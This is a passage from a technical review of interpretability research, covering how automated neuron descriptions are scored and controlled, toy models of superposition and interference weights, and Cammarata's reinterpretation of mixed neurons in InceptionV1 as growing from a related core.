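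Neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except in tasks involving numbers, where they had a somewhat larger effect. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough, and concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for causal analysis. But even a perfectly described neuron could fail this test if the task depends on many neurons. Comparing neurons chosen by description with neurons chosen by measured activations gives stronger evidence against the descriptions, because the activations identified useful neurons that the descriptions missed.

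Part of the difficulty was vague wording. More than 30% of the descriptions in the dataset contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta or mozzarella, so two people could disagree about whether the description had failed.

### Training the explainer and the simulator

These results concern an old model and an early explainer. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce improved both the writing and the scoring of descriptions in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because these neurons are gated, they described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

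The largest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. For each pole, the explainer wrote 25 candidates from varying sets of 10 to 20 examples. In one case, the examples came from English, Russian and Italian text on unrelated subjects. A candidate about technical information scored 0.01, while one about the word fragment "ab", including its Cyrillic equivalent, scored 0.86. Someone who looked only at the texts' subjects would have thought the neuron was polysemantic.

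Choi and colleagues then trained the explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions. With 50 candidates, the trained explainer did as well as the untrained one would have done with about 150. They also trained a small simulator to predict activations directly, which made it affordable to score so many candidates. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert. The expert was one of the researchers, chosen because they had outscored three colleagues in a trial. The expert could revise each description after seeing its score but wrote only about three per neuron, so the explainer had the advantage of more attempts.

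The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 overstates how much descriptions improved between 2023 and 2024. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a larger simulator that had no special training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the explainer and 0.34 for the expert. The studies also used different models and test texts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained simulator might learn links between wording and activations that a human reader would not recognise, which would raise scores without making descriptions clearer.

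The averages also hide large differences between neurons. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores had two peaks, with one group of neurons much easier to describe than the other. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that fired on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggested that superposition might be the cause. Their descriptions covered only the strongest firings, and explained when a neuron fires but not what it adds to the output.

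### Several descriptions for one neuron

One way to describe a neuron that responds to both tennis and volcanoes is to write a separate description for each. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this by grouping the texts that activate a neuron and describing each group. For each neuron, PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of average activations. A separate network turns each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group from its 20 excerpts with the highest activations.

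To test a label, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it, and compared the neuron's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a text written to fit the label activates the neuron more than a random text does. A label that does no better than chance scores 0.5. Pairing each of the ten texts with each random text gives 10,000 pairs, so if the text written for the label has the higher activation in 8,500 of them, the AUC is 0.85.

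They tested 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, 20 from each of three layers, and used the descriptions by Bills and colleagues as a baseline. As checks, they also swapped descriptions between neurons and had Gemini label groups of random sentences.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Average AUC of all descriptions | Average AUC of the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| PRISM, swapped between neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |
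| PRISM, written from random sentences | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bills and colleagues, one per neuron | 0.64 | – |

The paper compares PRISM's 0.85, the best of five attempts, with the 0.64 that Bills and colleagues got from a single attempt, and presents the difference as an improvement. But choosing the best of five descriptions of other neurons was enough to reach 0.65. The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is better evidence that PRISM's descriptions fit their neurons, because both scores come from five attempts. On average, a PRISM description did about as well as one by Bills and colleagues.

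Five descriptions of similar quality could still be more useful than one if they covered more of the neuron's firings. The AUC tests whether texts that fit a description activate the neuron, but it doesn't measure how many of the neuron's firings the descriptions cover.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were weaker. The best of five descriptions averaged 0.71, but all descriptions together averaged 0.52, barely above chance. A method that gives each neuron a single description, based partly on its output, reached 0.55. The paper reports no results with swapped descriptions for Llama, so it is unclear how much of the 0.71 comes from having five attempts.

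*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* also measures how polysemantic a neuron is by comparing the five descriptions that PRISM always produces. A monosemantic neuron should get five similar ones. For one neuron, nearly every label mentioned units of time, and a researcher who labelled the same groups without seeing Gemini's answers chose "time measurements". For Llama, a neuron's five descriptions often differed from one another nearly as much as descriptions taken from random neurons. Llama's neurons may be highly polysemantic, or many of the descriptions may be wrong, since their average AUC was 0.52.

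Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, split up the description instead of the texts. GPT-4o writes a long account of everything that might activate the neuron, then breaks it into separate conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and the one nearest the centre of each group becomes a description. GPT-4o then revises each description up to five times. Each time, it is given the earlier versions and their scores, writes eight new candidates and keeps the one from which a simulator best predicts the neuron's activations.

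Liu and colleagues tested the 200 neurons that fired most often in each of four layers in three models. The table shows the range across layers.

| Model | Average descriptions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

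Revision raised the scores in every layer. But the baseline was the same method without revision, so the experiment doesn't show whether several descriptions are better than one. Liu and colleagues compared their descriptions with ones from Transluce's method, but only by printing them side by side, without scores.

Some of the gain may also come from selecting candidates that happened to suit the scoring text. Liu and colleagues describe choosing revisions by their scores on held-out text but do not mention using separate text for the final measurement. When Choi and colleagues rescored their chosen descriptions on new text, scores fell by an average of 0.04. A similar drop would remove most of the gain of about 0.05 in Llama, but only part of the roughly 0.10 gain in Qwen.

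The number of descriptions is also a poor measure of how many unrelated things a neuron responds to. Transluce's method described one Llama neuron as firing on the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis and Stillwater, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gave it three descriptions: the token "Rolla", a city in Missouri; towns known for particular institutions or events; and towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of the same subject. Another neuron received six descriptions, all about computer code, including two about the start of a comment.

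### Controls against empty descriptions

The more descriptions a neuron has, the more likely it is that one of them will fit by chance. If a wrong description has a 20% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Evaluation rules can make this worse. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a language model to judge which of two descriptions better explains an example. The judge is instructed not to favour longer descriptions, but also to let a description covering several themes win if any one of them fits, without penalising the rest. Each added theme therefore gives a description another chance to match.

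One way to deal with this is to compare methods using the same number of attempts, as PRISM does with its swapped descriptions. Another is to apply the two tests of Huang and colleagues to the whole list. Adding a description can't reduce the share of firings that the list covers, but a wrong or vague one will make it cover texts on which the neuron doesn't fire. Neither PRISM nor NeuronScope reports both kinds of error for a neuron's full set of descriptions.

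A method might also produce convincing descriptions of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many small regions without correcting for chance findings. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights, in which some activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative across 300 reviews. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove this result, and the demonstration did not involve written descriptions.

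Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested written descriptions in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to represent a model's activations using a few features from a long list, on normal Pythia models and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then described a sample of the features. To score a description, they marked tokens as activating the feature, correctly in some excerpts and incorrectly in others, and asked the language model to use the description to identify the correctly marked excerpts.

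In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. In smaller models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage. Scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's initial vector with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared.

This last result suggests why random networks can get good scores. A random network still receives a consistent vector for each token, so some features will fire reliably on a particular word. A description that names that word is accurate, even though the network has learned nothing. Features in the random networks tended to fire on just one or a few different tokens. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues studied features of the residual stream, so their results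 don't show how well descriptions of MLP neurons would score in a random network.

Different controls address different ways in which a description can mislead.

| Control | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Swap descriptions between neurons | Does the description fit this neuron better than others? |
| Use new text for the final score | Did the description only fit the text used to choose it? |
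| Write texts that should activate the neuron | Is the description too broad? |
| Repeat the method on a network with random weights | Did training produce the pattern? |
| Repeat the method on random directions | Are neurons easier to describe than arbitrary mixtures of them? |
| Change the neuron's activation | Does the model use what the description names? |

The random-direction test matters most for the dispute over whether neurons are worth studying. If descriptions of random directions scored as well as descriptions of neurons, a high score would be no reason to prefer neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that single coordinates of BERT's final vector had no advantage over random directions. Unlike that vector, an MLP layer has a privileged basis, so its neurons could still score higher than random directions.

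These checks need not take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can rotate activations at random or shuffle labels without retraining the model. With B random repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 repetitions are enough to get below 0.05. Describing features has become cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

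Causal tests are harder to run on every neuron. Bills and colleagues proposed one that replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the average activation)

If using the neuron's average activation shifts the model's predictions by 0.08 and using the simulator's numbers shifts them by 0.02, the score is 0.75. A description that does no better than the average scores zero. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues relied mainly on correlation because this test was expensive, and found that the two methods gave reasonably similar results. A description that passes this test captures activity that affects the model's output. Failure is harder to interpret because other parts of a network can compensate when researchers change one neuron.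 Even a neuron with an accurate description may therefore appear to have no effect.

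## Superposition as a cause of mixed neurons

Superposition explains mixed neurons as a result of a network having fewer dimensions than features. Such a network must either leave some features out or let them overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when overlap works better than leaving features out. They generated the data themselves, so they knew exactly what the features were, which nobody knows for a language model.

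### A network with too few dimensions

The network receives a list of feature values, x, compresses it into a shorter list, h, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights in which each column is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives one number per feature, which measures how far h points in that feature's direction. The network then adds a learned constant from b to each number and applies ReLU.

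The researchers varied two properties of the features. Sparsity, S, is the probability that a feature is absent, with a value of zero. When a feature is present, its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Importance, I, is how much errors on a feature count in training:

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − outputᵢ)²

One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important, placed their directions at right angles and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it represented more than five by letting directions overlap. The overlap began among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important. A version of the network without the final ReLU kept only the top five, however rare the features were.

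### Three features in two dimensions

A network with two dimensions might place the directions of three equally important features, A, B and C, 120 degrees apart. If each direction has a length of 1 and b is zero, each feature adds its full value to its own reading and subtracts half that value from the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

| Features present | Values (A, B, C) | Readings | Output after ReLU |
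|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, and B weakly | (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| A, B and C | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so the network recovers the feature exactly. When two features, A and B, are both present at full strength, each comes back at half its value. If A is at full strength but B is weak, B disappears. All three features cancel out if they are present at full strength.

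This arrangement pays off because rare features seldom occur together. Two independent features that are each present 5% of the time coincide only 0.25% of the time. To see how much this matters, suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. The average squared error with overlapping directions is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3

The first term covers the cases where exactly two features are present, and the second covers the case where all three are. The network could instead give A and B a dimension each and drop C. Its best guess for C is then always p, and its average squared error is p(1 − p).

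| How often each feature is present | Error with overlap | Error if C is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.563 | 0.250 |

Overlap is the better of these two arrangements whenever each feature is present less than a third of the time. The better choice also depends on how important each feature is. If errors on C count only a hundredth as much as errors on A and B, and each feature is present 5% of the time, dropping C gives a weighted error of 0.0005 and overlap gives 0.0026, so the network does better without C.

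Elhage and colleagues found that networks switched abruptly from dropping a feature to overlapping it with others. With two features and one dimension, the best solution jumped from ignoring one feature to representing both in opposite directions. In larger networks, groups of features formed regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. To the researchers, some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true", and they thought it might be peculiar to the toy model.

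They also tested features that were not independent. Where possible, the network gave perpendicular directions to features that tended to occur together, and let features that rarely occurred together overlap. This makes sense because overlapping features interfere with each other only when both are present. If superposition causes mixed neurons, those neurons should tend to combine things that seldom appear in the same input. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts would fit this pattern if few training images show both.

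ReLU is essential to these results. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, considers two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with ReLU recovers almost all their variation, while any purely linear readout misses at least half of it. The number of dimensions needed also depends on how many features are active at once. For a single linear readout to work for every combination of active features, the dimensions must grow nearly with the square of the number active, so twice as many active features need about four times the dimensions. A method that searches for the smallest set of features that could have produced h needs only about twice as many. Transformer layers use weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinearity rather than such a search, so estimates based on the search method may overstate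 how many features a transformer can use.

### Sharing out the dimensions

In the triangle example, three features share two dimensions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i. For A in the triangle, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−0.5)² + (−0.5)² = 1.5, so its capacity is 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. If the network drops C instead, the capacities are 1, 1 and 0, which also add up to 2.

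Each feature's capacity is between 0 and 1, and the total across features can't exceed the number of dimensions, so features compete for a fixed supply during training. In the best allocation, a little extra capacity would bring the same benefit to every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if its benefit from extra capacity would still be above this shared level at a capacity of 1, and it gets no capacity if its benefit would be below that level even at 0.

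Scherlis and colleagues worked this out in full for a network that has to add up the squares of its inputs, each multiplied by an importance v, with too few squaring units to handle each input separately. The result depends on kurtosis, k, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. At 3 or below, each feature gets a full dimension or nothing. Above 3, features share dimensions if

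2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

where λ is a threshold set by the competition for space. A feature that is present 5% of the time, and then takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, has a kurtosis of 20. Features like this share dimensions if their importance is between about 11% and 100% of the threshold. If they are present 0.1% of the time, kurtosis is 1,000 and the range starts at 0.2%. Rarity therefore makes sharing possible for a much wider range of features, although an important enough feature still gets its own dimension. With six features and three dimensions, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as the other five gets a full dimension however rare they all are.

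A feature can have a full dimension to itself without having a dedicated neuron, because rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change any feature's capacity. The rotation doesn't change the network's output either, since the output depends on the sum of the squared readings, which is the squared length of a vector. The theory therefore predicts which features will share dimensions, but not which neurons will look mixed.

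### Adding neurons to the toy model

The toy model has a similar limitation. Its hidden layer, h, is linear and has no privileged basis, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a variant with neurons in the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, some neurons represented two or more, often alongside others that still represented only one. So both kinds of neuron can exist in the same layer, and a layer with a privileged basis can still contain superposition.

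However, the hidden ReLU had no useful role in this task, which was only to copy the input. Given a bias in the hidden layer, the network shifted all the readings above zero, where ReLU leaves them unchanged. The researchers then chose a task that requires ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature, with values between −1 and 1. The standard method uses two neurons per feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

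With 40 neurons, this method can handle only 20 of the 100 features. When features were rare enough, the trained network handled more features than it had neurons. Researchers call this "computation in superposition" because the neurons transform features while representing several at once.

The network sometimes used one neuron to limit the damage another caused. In a simple example, a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½. It adds half its activation to A's output and twice its activation to B's.

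| Input | Activation | Added to A's output | Added to B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| A = 0, B = −1 | ½ | ¼ (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

A badly disturbs B but is hardly disturbed by it. A second neuron corrects for this by firing when A is positive and pushing B's output below zero, which the final ReLU then sets to zero. The correction fails if B is also present, because it removes B's real value along with the error.

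Many neurons in these toy networks had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while weaker ones came from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues noted that language-model neurons often behave in the same way, but called the resemblance only suggestive. The pattern could have other causes. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron, for example, also fires weakly for things related to its main subject. The toy networks could not show weak firing for related features because most of their features were independent of one another.

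### Interference in the weights

Overlapping directions also create unwanted connections between features. A perfect network for the triangle example would connect each feature only to its own output, but WᵀW also contains a connection of −0.5 from each feature to each of the others. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The weights in WᵀW are "virtual", meaning that the network does not store them, but we can calculate them by multiplying the weights that it does store.

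Olah and colleagues at Anthropic trained the toy model twice, from different random starts, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, which gives 10,000 virtual weights. The real weights, which help the network do its task, were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

Researchers have considered two definitions of an interference weight. One is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, though we know the ideal value only for a toy model. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it reduces the loss or leaves it unchanged.

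In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so size alone could not separate them. Testing each weight by removing it is impractical for large models, since 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on the feature it connects to, and found them promising for identifying the weights that reduce the loss most. They described all these results as very preliminary.

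In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson moved from toy models to language. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. It had 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, they used features as units instead. To get these, they trained a second network to reproduce the MLP layer's output using 4,096 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions in the text, features and output scores, about 331 million in all.

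Turner, Wu and Batson scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

Here the list a gives the amount the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the probabilities p that the model gives the tokens. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of a single token. If that token has a probability of 30%, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the effectiveness is 0.105. If the token's probability is 0.01%, the effectiveness is only about 0.00005. The weight is about 2,100 times as effective when it acts on the more probable token.

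Helpfulness is the average change in the model's prediction error when the researchers remove the weight. A weight is helpful if removing it raises the error and harmful if the error falls. This is a more direct test, but most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating the average takes a lot of text. The researchers calculated effectiveness for every virtual weight using about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness only for samples and selected examples.

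One example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". The largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output score favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the model's predictions, it makes them worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model usually keep the probability of "utions" low. When Turner, Wu and Batson ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped down the list. The top two tokens were "T" and "E", which both make sense in text in capitals.

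Only some large weights are misleading. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text favoured pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, some of the largest weights favoured Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down, though harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

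Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each group, the best weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. The researchers could remove many of the least effective weights with little effect on the model's predictions.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in prediction error (nats) |
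|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

For comparison, the model's error at the end of training was about 3.33 nats. Even after this pruning, the model had far too many connections for a person to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average, although some of these averages were too close to zero to be sure those weights helped. By one estimate, keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner, Wu and Batson think a better choice of units would help more than a better way to filter weights.

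The study gives strong evidence of interference in a trained language model, but not evidence that the model's neurons are in superposition. The connection from "IN" to "utions" involves no neurons and passes only through the residual stream, which has 256 dimensions for 4,096 tokens. Interference could also make it harder to read circuits from neurons. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, neurons in different layers would still be connected through the crowded residual stream, so some large weights between them could be interference.

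### Does superposition stop at the residual stream?

Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The claim covers only transformers at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress its features. Linsefors gives four reasons for this view, and the experiments above support some better than others.

Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In the one-layer model studied by Turner, Wu and Batson, for example, the stream's 256 dimensions carry information about 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions as well as the output of 1,024 neurons. In a deeper model, the neurons of every layer write to the same stream. This is a good reason to expect more superposition in the stream, but it doesn't show that the neurons have enough space for all their features.

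Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√1,024, or 0.03. If ten other features are active, they interfere with a feature of value 1 by about √10 × 0.03, or 0.1. If each of 30 layers added an independent error of this size and nothing removed it, the total would be about √30 × 0.1, or 0.55, which would often make it hard to tell whether the feature was present.

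A network can remove some of the noise, but Linsefors thinks that error correction is probably not worthwhile. The toy models show two drawbacks. ReLU can remove small errors, but it also shrinks or removes weak features, as with B at 0.4 in the triangle example. In the absolute-value task, the network used a whole neuron, which could have represented something else, to cancel another neuron's interference. Training still found this solution, so error correction was worthwhile at least in that small network. The task has only one step, so it doesn't test whether the same holds when errors can accumulate over many layers.

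The remaining reason comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts. Goodfire's version, VPD, tries to split them so that only a small fraction of the parts are needed on any input. According to Linsefors, VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If the neurons were computing many more functions than there were neurons, we might expect VPD to find more parts than neurons.

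However, the number of parts may underestimate the number of functions. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that must double two features. If it represents one feature with positive values and the other with negative values in the same dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Parameter decomposition might count this as one part, although the network performs two operations on two features. Olah and colleagues add that features that overlap in other ways share weights only partly, and counting one part then seems less natural.

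Research on computation in superposition gives Linsefors's view some support. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of true-or-false tasks in which few inputs are active. A network of fixed depth that can compute every task in such a family needs more neurons than a layer that only stores the answers. So features may fit in the residual stream even when the same number of neurons could not compute them. But the result doesn't rule out computation in superposition.

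A toy network by Braun and colleagues seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with just 50 neurons, an apparent example of computation in superposition. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions and ignored the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to a flaw in the task. The network's residual stream accidentally mixed the inputs, which added a linear mixture of them to the target, and the neurons could help to reproduce that mixture. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing, up to a point, and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. The absolute-value experiment used a different network, so this finding doesn't explain its results.

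The best evidence against Linsefors from a real language model is the group of mixed neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, which together identified "social security". Those models were older and had ungated neurons, so the finding suggests that superposition can occur in MLP neurons, but not that it is common in current models. Cammarata goes further than Linsefors by also rejecting superposition as the explanation for the best-known mixed neurons in image models.

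Language models can also store more facts than they have neurons, and Linsefors asks how they could do this without superposition. Part of the answer is that storage depends on the number of weights. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate, without any training, the weights of an MLP layer that stores a given set of facts. The number of weights the layer needs for F facts grows in proportion to F log F, the best rate possible in theory. Earlier experiments found that trained language models come close to this rate.

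A layer with 1,024 neurons and a residual stream of 256 dimensions has 524,288 weights. If storing F facts took exactly F log₂ F weights, the layer could store about 35,000 facts, or 34 for every neuron. Each neuron would then have to help with many facts, but that wouldn't make it polysemantic. For example, a neuron that fires only for French cities could help a model recall the country, language and currency of hundreds of places. Such a layer is in superposition if we count every fact as a separate feature, but not necessarily if we count "French city" as the feature.

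### Mixtures that arise by chance

Lecomte and colleagues showed that a network can develop mixed neurons even when it has enough neurons for every feature. Ait Hou and Hwa cite this work as evidence that polysemanticity doesn't require a shortage of capacity. Haider and colleagues attribute these mixed neurons to the random weights at the start of training, which can place a neuron close to several concepts. Researchers call the result incidental polysemanticity.

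Suppose a neuron's starting weights make it respond slightly to both tennis and volcanoes. Each response is already a little useful, so training may strengthen both. The neuron then represents two unrelated features, even if another neuron is unused.

Such coincidences can happen even when neurons greatly outnumber features. Suppose each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about five shared pairs. With 10,000 neurons, there would still be about one shared pair for every two networks, on average. Real training is not this random, since features influence one another and starting weights can change, but the example shows why a few spare neurons may not be enough to prevent mixtures.

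If superposition causes mixed neurons, they should tend to combine features that rarely occur together, since those interfere least. If the mixing results only by chance from the starting weights, there should be no such preference, and networks trained from different random starts should combine different features. A network should also be able to separate an accidental mixture with little loss, because it has unused neurons. To separate features in superposition, it would have to drop some of them or use more neurons.

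## Growth from a related core as a cause of mixed neurons

Two findings in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did much to convince researchers that networks store unrelated things together. Both came from studying InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories. Cammarata has since changed his mind about what the findings mean. In an essay published on 15 October 2026, he argues that most mixed neurons begin with one pattern and spread to related ones during training, a process he calls recursive generalization.

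If mixed neurons grow from a related core, the features that share a neuron usually have something to do with each other, and researchers can study neurons directly. If superposition is the cause, the network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers can learn very little from a neuron's particular mixture.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To find out what it responds to, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, in which a program repeatedly changes an image's pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting pictures contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The researchers denied that the neuron was detecting something cats and cars have in common.

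Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, according to Gao (高, 2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, pointed car fronts and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels produce negative readings, which InceptionV1's ReLU sets to zero. Researchers can still use the readings from before the ReLU to see what lies at the opposite end of the scale from a V.

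On this account, the 2020 pictures were misleading because InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, and the visualization program tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team used a newer version that keeps the artificial image close to the activations that real photographs produce. But if the whiskers and fur raised the neuron's activation at all, the neuron responds to them to some degree, even if it responds more to V shapes. The V explanation also has to account for the furry legs.

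One way to test a proposed shared feature is to use it to predict new triggers. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, considers the idea that a cat-and-car neuron detects sleekness. If it did, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but according to the article, researchers who tried experiments of this kind found that only cats and cars did. For 4e:55, the foxes, flames and fireboats suggest that there is a shared feature. They are stronger evidence if the researchers had the V idea before they looked for them. A stricter test would check that drawings of plain V shapes activate the neuron and that photographs of round-faced cats and blunt-fronted cars do not.

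### The car circuit

One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its part of the image with windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found no dedicated car neuron in the next layer, where the car neuron fed into several neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs.

They took this to mean that the mixing was useful to the network, because it already had a neuron just for cars before the next layer combined cars with dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks.

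For this to work, a later layer must be able to separate the car from the dogs. Suppose a car activates ten dog neurons at 0.3 each, while a typical dog activates just one of them at 1. A later neuron that adds all ten activations gets 3 for the car and 1 for the dog, so it can detect cars by firing only when the sum is above 2.

Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses the combination in this way, that he never saw another circuit like it and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one. His team used automated agents to trace the circuit and ablate parts of it. Gao reports that they concluded the "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides. The visualizations showed dogs because the training images contained far more dogs than cars. A car seen from the front activates these neurons for the same reason a dog does, and circuits for both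 cars and dogs in later layers use their output.

Storing a car feature among dog neurons is of little use if no later layer can recover it, so the absence of such a layer is stronger evidence than the new label. Reinterpreting this one circuit removes a well-known reason to believe in superposition, but it does not show that superposition never happens. The evidence from the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, and from the mixed "social security" neurons in older language models, does not depend on this circuit.

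### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's main example of recursive generalization comes from a language model. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first extension was based on spelling and the second on meaning. Cammarata compares the process to a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches.

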